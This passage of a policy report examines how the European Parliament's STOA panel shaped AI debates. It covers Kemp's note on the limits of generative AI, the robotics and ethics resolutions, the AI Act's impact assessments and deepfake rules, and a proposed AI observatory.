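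Benifei's second hope conflicts with a warning Bedsted gave a few days earlier in the European Science-Media Hub's *Can digital tools revive European democracy?* (2026). The obvious way for AI to help an institution understand thousands of citizens is to summarise what they wrote. Bedsted objected that citizens should negotiate and define the result themselves. If an AI summary can replace their deliberation, he argued, it can also replace that of politicians. His argument is strong when applied to citizens' assemblies, where people meet to reach a common view, but weaker for ordinary consultations, where nobody deliberates and an official has to summarise the replies anyway.

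### The case that generative AI is reaching its limits

STOA's boldest statement on generative AI is a short note from November 2025. David Kemp (2025), an official in the Scientific Foresight Unit, argued in *What if generative AI is reaching its limits?* that the technology has faults that more data, more computing power and smarter training might not fix.

He started from how the models work. They divide text, images or sound into small units called tokens and build a map of the statistical relationships between them. The map has billions of parameters and assumes almost nothing about what form the relationships take, which is why the models can find very subtle patterns. Kemp traced most of their faults to the same design:

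- They produce plausible falsehoods, because they can mistake noise in the training data for a real pattern.
- They contradict logic, mathematics or the way the physical world works, especially in situations unlike those in the data.
- Nobody can explain how they reached an answer, since a printout of billions of parameters explains nothing. A person who is supposed to supervise the system then has no good reason to trust it.
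- They need a great deal of energy and other resources.

Kemp wrote that optimists expect accuracy to come from larger models, with people or software to correct them, while pessimists point out that progress on the faults is slowing. He mostly sided with the pessimists, but he gave no figures for error rates over time. His comparison with traditional statistical regression also only partly supports his view. More data is the usual remedy for mistaking noise for a pattern, but it helps much less with cases outside the range of the data.

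Kemp wanted more research on "hybrid" systems, which combine pattern-finding with explicit knowledge. Neuro-symbolic systems add logical rules to a neural network. World models let a system plan by predicting what its environment will do. He also mentioned robots that learn by acting, and software modelled on human thought. He argued that explicit knowledge would check the model's guesses, save energy because the system would not have to learn everything from data, and let people inspect the reasoning. For many purposes he preferred narrow AI such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2020, Boucher had described a similar combination of neural networks and rules as part of a future wave of AI.

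Some of the examples fit this argument badly. MuZero, which Kemp cites as a world model, is known for mastering chess and Go without being given the rules, so it is a success for learning from data. Kemp also thought these approaches could give the EU a competitive advantage, but IBM, Meta and Google DeepMind built several of the systems he named.

The Commission's €700 million GenAI4EU programme mainly pays for applying generative AI in particular industries. Kemp proposed that the EU fund alternative approaches, from research to use, along with specialised AI. The money would come from existing programmes, the next long-term EU budget and its planned Competitiveness Fund. He did not suggest an amount.

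### How the note's claims hold up

The doubts about logic have held up least well. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 model in May 2025. Later models have scored far higher. Companies can train models for a well-known type of puzzle, so the scores may overstate the models' general ability. Still, Kemp had doubted smarter training as well as scale, and such a large rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that the approach is near its limits.

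There was already evidence from mathematics before the note came out. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A year later a version of the company's Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language.

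Kemp could fairly claim AlphaProof as a hybrid. Lean applies explicit logical rules and rejects any step that breaks them, however plausible the step looks, which is the kind of check on a model's guesses that he recommended. But Lean only checks the steps that a neural network proposes, whereas in many of Kemp's hybrids explicit rules are also used for part of the reasoning. Kemp had also listed automated correction among the optimists' remedies. AlphaProof therefore supports his case for checking a model's output, while Gemini's result counts against the doubt that a generative model can reason well without built-in rules.

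A proof checker also makes a model's opacity less of a problem, because mathematicians can trust a checked proof without knowing how the model arrived at it. Few other fields have such a checker. No program can certify that a diagnosis is correct or that a summary of citizens' views is fair, so Kemp's question about human supervision remains open for most of the uses that concern the Parliament.

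His worry about false outputs recurs in STOA's later work. Bådum and colleagues listed them among the risks of using AI in citizen participation, and Priess-Buchheit told the European Science-Media Hub in July 2026 that plausible information nobody can verify is a bigger danger than obvious falsehood. These warnings don't measure how often models go wrong, but even small error rates add up in longer tasks. A system with an independent 3% chance of error at each step would complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

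Energy also remains a constraint. By May 2026 STOA had published *What if AI data centres were put in space?*, a note about proposals to avoid the shortage of electricity on the ground. No one has proven that hybrid systems would need less energy at the same level of ability.

These results weaken the argument that the EU should move money away from generative AI because it has stopped improving. The money would be better spent on tools that check what the models produce, especially in fields such as medicine and law, which have nothing like Lean.

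## How STOA's work reached the AI Act debates

In June 2024, at the end of the parliamentary term, STOA's media service, the European Science-Media Hub, published a short account titled *STOA’s key work on artificial intelligence*. It said STOA had been "feeding the discussions in the EP" on the AI Act. The Hub made a stronger claim about five other digital laws, including the Data Act and the Digital Services Act, calling STOA's work "fundamental" to preparing the Parliament's discussions. It cited no document for either claim.

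STOA is more modest on its own AI page, where it says about itself only that it looked at AI from very early on. It cites the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), which worked from 2020 to 2022, as the example of the Parliament's leading role.

The documents support part of the media service's claim. Two resolutions that preceded the Act cite STOA studies, and several of the Act's rules resemble STOA's policy options. But a citation may only mean that an assistant added a title to a list, and two texts can be similar because they share a source. Better evidence that a rule came from STOA would be a detail in it that had appeared only in a STOA study, or a negotiator who remembers taking the idea from one.

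### The robotics resolution of February 2017

STOA published *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems*, the pilot for its foresight method, in June 2016. The study covered robots and other software-controlled machines in areas such as healthcare, farming, manufacturing and transport. On 16 February 2017 the Parliament asked the Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics, in a resolution adopted by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. The resolution cites the STOA study in its opening list of references and has sections on driverless vehicles, care robots and medical robots, which the study also covered.

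The resolution's best-known ideas were a register of advanced robots, a European agency for robotics, compulsory insurance and, in the long run, a possible legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots. All of these were already in the draft that the rapporteur, Mady Delvaux, completed on 31 May 2016, shortly before the study came out. The legal affairs committee may have heard STOA's interim results, but a survey of the laws that robots might strain probably helped it choose which areas of law to examine more than which measures to call for.

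The committee also had its own study, which the legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans wrote for one of the Parliament's policy departments. She firmly rejected legal personality for robots. MEPs don't have to follow the studies they commission or cite, and the resolution still asked the Commission to consider the idea.

### The ethics resolution of October 2020 and the Commission's proposal

STOA left its clearest mark on the resolution of 20 October 2020 on the ethics of AI, which the Parliament adopted by 559 votes to 44 with 88 abstentions. The references include five STOA publications:

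- the 2019 study of algorithmic accountability by Koene and colleagues
- the 2020 study of ethical frameworks by Bird and colleagues
- the 2018 essays on whether to fear AI
- two short papers on law and ethics

The essays are an odd choice for a resolution that calls for a new law, because their foreword warns against needless legislation. Whoever compiled the list seems to have wanted to include everything STOA had on the subject.

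MEPs attached a complete draft regulation to the resolution. The draft would have had national supervisory authorities assess high-risk AI and would have protected people who report breaches. Koene and colleagues had similarly proposed support for whistleblowers and a regulator that sorts systems by risk. However, MEPs could have written the same draft without reading STOA's study, because similar ideas had appeared elsewhere. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed a five-level risk scale in October 2019, and the European Commission had proposed a risk-based approach in a white paper in February 2020. The EU had also adopted a general directive on whistleblowers in 2019.

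Under the EU treaties, the Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it wrote in the explanatory memorandum that it had taken the October resolution into account. Documents therefore link STOA's studies to the resolution, and the resolution to the proposal.

Little of the content made it into the Commission's proposal, and the Commission relied on STOA's work only slightly, if at all. It set aside the Parliament's draft and based its proposal on EU product safety law, under which most makers of high-risk systems check their own products before selling them. It chose binding rules for high-risk AI with voluntary codes for other systems, after comparing this option in its impact assessment with a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, binding rules for high-risk AI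 only, and binding rules for all AI. For evidence it had 1,215 responses to its consultation on the white paper and a supporting study by outside consultants and the Brussels think tank CEPS.

### AIDA's report of 2022

AIDA began work in September 2020. In November 2021 its rapporteur, the German MEP Axel Voss, presented a 43-page draft, the European Parliament's *Projet de rapport sur l’intelligence artificielle à l’ère du numérique* (2021). The committee adopted the final version by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, and the full Parliament adopted it in May 2022.

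By then the Commission's proposal was a year old, so AIDA could only influence what the Parliament did with it. It was well placed to do so because its chair, the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, became one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, with Brando Benifei.

AIDA had many sources of advice besides STOA. The committee held its own hearings and commissioned its own research, including a paper on the geopolitics of AI from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Agence Europe's *European Council on Foreign Relations warns of geopolitical risks of artificial intelligence* describes that June 2021 paper as confirming the importance of regulating AI according to risk, which was already the Commission's approach.

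One passage in AIDA's report resembles STOA's work. It calls AI an umbrella term for many old and new techniques, which is close to how Boucher had introduced the subject in 2019 and 2020, but many introductions to AI begin this way. The European Parliament's *Relazione AIDA Intelligenza Artificiale* (2022) also lists such a broad range of references that an entry there is little help in tracing the source of any particular paragraph. They include the regulations that set up the European Defence Fund and the EU's supercomputing programme.

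### A worked example: impact assessments

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is the part of the final law most likely to have come from STOA's work. Before using certain high-risk systems, an organisation must work out whom they could harm and how. Koene and colleagues had recommended a similar assessment for public bodies in April 2019. The Commission left it out of its 2021 proposal, but the Parliament added it in the amendments it adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The Council then agreed to a narrower version.

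| | Koene and colleagues (2019) | Parliament's amendments (2023) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Public bodies, and companies where the possible harm is severe and irreversible | Almost all organisations using high-risk AI | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Dealing with harm | A published plan to reduce it | A detailed plan, without which the organisation may not use the system | Measures to take if the harm occurs |
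| Outside comment | The public comments before the final version | Equality bodies, consumer agencies and others get six weeks to respond | Optional |
| Access for outside researchers | Yes | No | No |
| Publication | Full results | A summary, from public authorities | A summary, from public authorities, with exceptions for policing and migration |
| Repetition | At regular intervals | When circumstances change | When circumstances change |

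In all three columns, the organisation that uses the system, and not only the company that built it, has to consider the consequences in advance. The Parliament's version was stricter than STOA's in one respect, since an organisation with no plan for reducing the harm could not go ahead. The final Act is weaker than either. An organisation sends its results to the supervisory authority on a template, and the public sees at most a summary.

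There is a citation too, since the October 2020 resolution lists the accountability study. But MEPs could have found the idea in many other places:

- The AI Now Institute's original proposal dates from 2018.
- The GDPR already required an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data, and told organisations to ask the people affected for their views where appropriate.
- Canada's government adopted a directive in 2019 that made federal departments assess their automated decision systems.
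- The Commission's expert group on AI recommended a "fundamental rights impact assessment", under that name, in its ethics guidelines of April 2019, the same month as STOA's study.
- The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights called for such assessments in December 2020.
- More than 100 civil society organisations asked for them in November 2021, in a joint statement written specifically about the AI Act.

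In October 2021 the Parliament itself had also called for compulsory fundamental rights assessments before the police or the courts use AI. The internal market and civil liberties committees, which led on the Act, debated some 3,000 amendments on 30 June 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reports that MEPs pressed for assessments to protect fundamental rights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, says in *European Parliament Sets Up Working Group* that its members also met MEPs from both committees while the Act was being written.

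The most distinctive part of the procedure that Koene and colleagues recommended was access for outside researchers. Neither the amendment nor the Act includes it, though one would expect some trace of it if the negotiators had worked from the STOA study. The name of the assessment in Article 27 also suggests other sources, namely the Commission's expert group and the civil society campaign. STOA's study probably helped make the idea familiar in the Parliament in 2019 and 2020, but it is unlikely to be the reason that Article 27 exists.

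### Deepfakes and biometrics

The deepfakes study of July 2021 has a better claim to have influenced the Act, because it responded directly to the Commission's proposal. It pointed out that the proposal required people who published deepfakes to disclose them, but did not require the companies that made the software to label anything. One of its policy options was to make those companies build labelling into their tools. Article 50 of the final Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that a machine can detect it.

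That is a close match on a specific gap in the bill, but later events weaken STOA's claim. Image generators and ChatGPT became popular in 2022, China introduced labelling rules for synthetic media in January 2023, and American companies promised the White House that July to develop watermarks. By late 2023, the negotiators could easily have thought of labels without the two-year-old study. They also rejected another of the study's options, classifying deepfake technology as high-risk.

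In December 2021, STOA warned about biometric systems that guess people's mood or ethnic group, but the EU's data protection authorities had already called for bans on both kinds of system that June. The final Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and it bans sorting people by biometric data to infer their race or political opinions. STOA's study may have strengthened the case for these bans.

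The Act does not name STOA, but its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, refer to the expert group's ethics guidelines and to the Parliament's resolution of October 2020. That resolution in turn cites the five STOA publications.

### C4AI, events and people

STOA may also have influenced the debates through conversations that were never published. It held these mainly through C4AI, the AI centre it set up in December 2019. In its annual report for 2021, STOA (2022) said the centre's purpose was to promote public trust, transparency and reflection on the future of AI. In practice, C4AI helped MEPs keep track of AI technology and of the laws going through the Parliament. It also ran a programme with a network of parliamentarians organised by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

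STOA created an International Advisory Board in 2020. Its 31 members came from universities, international organisations, companies, civil society and think tanks, and first met in February 2021. At the board's second meeting that June, STOA asked members for their views on the proposed AI Act. The discussion was well timed, two months after the Commission's proposal and a year before the committees debated their amendments. It is the most direct contact on record between STOA's advisers and the Act, but its influence on particular amendments cannot be traced. Because some members came from companies, MEPs could have heard some of the same views from lobbyists.

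STOA held all 15 of its 2021 events online because of the pandemic, and few dealt directly with the AI Act. One workshop covered AI and space technologies in land management, and the March workshop with Yoshua Bengio dealt with new technologies in general. Thierry Breton, the commissioner whose department had drafted the Act, was the opening speaker at that year's annual lecture, on edge computing and 6G. Such events keep a panel in touch with the people who write laws, but that doesn't mean the panel changes those laws.

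C4AI faded from view. By April 2026 STOA presented its AI work on a page that did not mention the centre at all.

Panel members are another route, since they all sit on other committees. The internal market committee, one of the two that led on the Act, has nominated members to the panel for two decades. Eva Kaili, who chaired STOA from 2017 to 2021, then became the Parliament vice-president responsible for STOA and held that post until December 2022, while the committees were working on their amendments to the Act. An MEP who has attended a STOA presentation can use its ideas in a negotiation without citing a source, and may not remember where they came from.

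### What research says about influence

Independent scholars have published little that measures STOA's influence. Much of the favourable testimony, including Van Woensel's on the 2016 pilot, comes from insiders.

The American sociologist Carol Weiss argued in 1979 that policy-makers seldom base a decision directly on a study. More often, ideas from research gradually change how they see a problem, and sometimes they use a study to support a position they already hold. STOA's record on AI fits both descriptions. The five references in the 2020 resolution look like support for an existing position, while the spread of impact assessments from specialist reports into ordinary parliamentary debate looks like gradual influence, with STOA as one source among several.

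To learn more, someone would have to interview Benifei, Tudorache and their assistants soon, before they forget. The assistants matter most because they did much of the drafting.

### The proposed AI observatory

On 12 November 2026 the Parliament adopted a resolution on the institutional aspects of AI by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Among other things, the non-binding resolution proposes a new source of advice on AI, a "European Parliament AI observatory", which would be an administrative unit supporting the committees. EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) reports that its tasks would include evaluating AI laws after adoption and analysing AI's effects on democracy and on the balance between the EU institutions.

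The rapporteur was Manolis Kefalogiannis, a Greek MEP from the European People's Party. He gave more detail about the plan in his draft of March 2026, the European Parliament's *Σχέδιο έκθεσης σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026). The observatory would be permanent, serve every committee and build up the Parliament's institutional memory on AI. It would look for gaps and overlaps between laws, monitor the AI systems the Parliament itself uses, and help track AI's effects on elections, but it would have no enforcement powers. Kefalogiannis also wanted the European AI Board, where national governments coordinate their application of the Act, to invite the observatory to its meetings.

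The draft names neither STOA nor EPRS, although it says that the observatory could draw on the Parliament's existing expertise and services. The omission is striking because the draft proposes independent advice on a technology that STOA has studied for a decade. STOA was also not mentioned when the constitutional affairs committee asked national parliaments for their opinion. In the European Parliament's *Invitation to the Inter-parliamentary Committee Meeting*, for 14 April 2026, the chair presented the observatory mainly as a way for parliaments to cooperate.

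On paper, the observatory would deal only with AI and spend much of its time on laws already in force, whereas STOA covers all of science and technology and tries to look ahead. STOA has never had to report each year on whether the AI Act is working.

In practice, the observatory's work would overlap with STOA's, because C4AI's job in 2021 was to help MEPs follow AI and the laws about it. EPRS also has a separate unit that evaluates laws after adoption, so the observatory might duplicate that unit's work even more than STOA's.

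Other MEPs have different plans for the same problem. The Parliament already has a working group that monitors how the Commission and national governments apply the AI Act. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Échange interparlementaire* (2026) records that the group met national MPs on 15 April 2026, the day after the constitutional affairs committee did, to discuss the test environments that each country must provide for AI developers. In June, a *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026), addressed to the leaders of the political groups, called for a full standing committee on AI and robotics. A standing committee would probably suit STOA best, because it would be an obvious user of STOA's studies on AI.

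Under both the draft and the adopted resolution, the observatory is to be "budget-neutral". If that means no extra spending, its staff would have to come from existing services, and the small Scientific Foresight Unit is one of the few places in the Parliament with people who know the subject.
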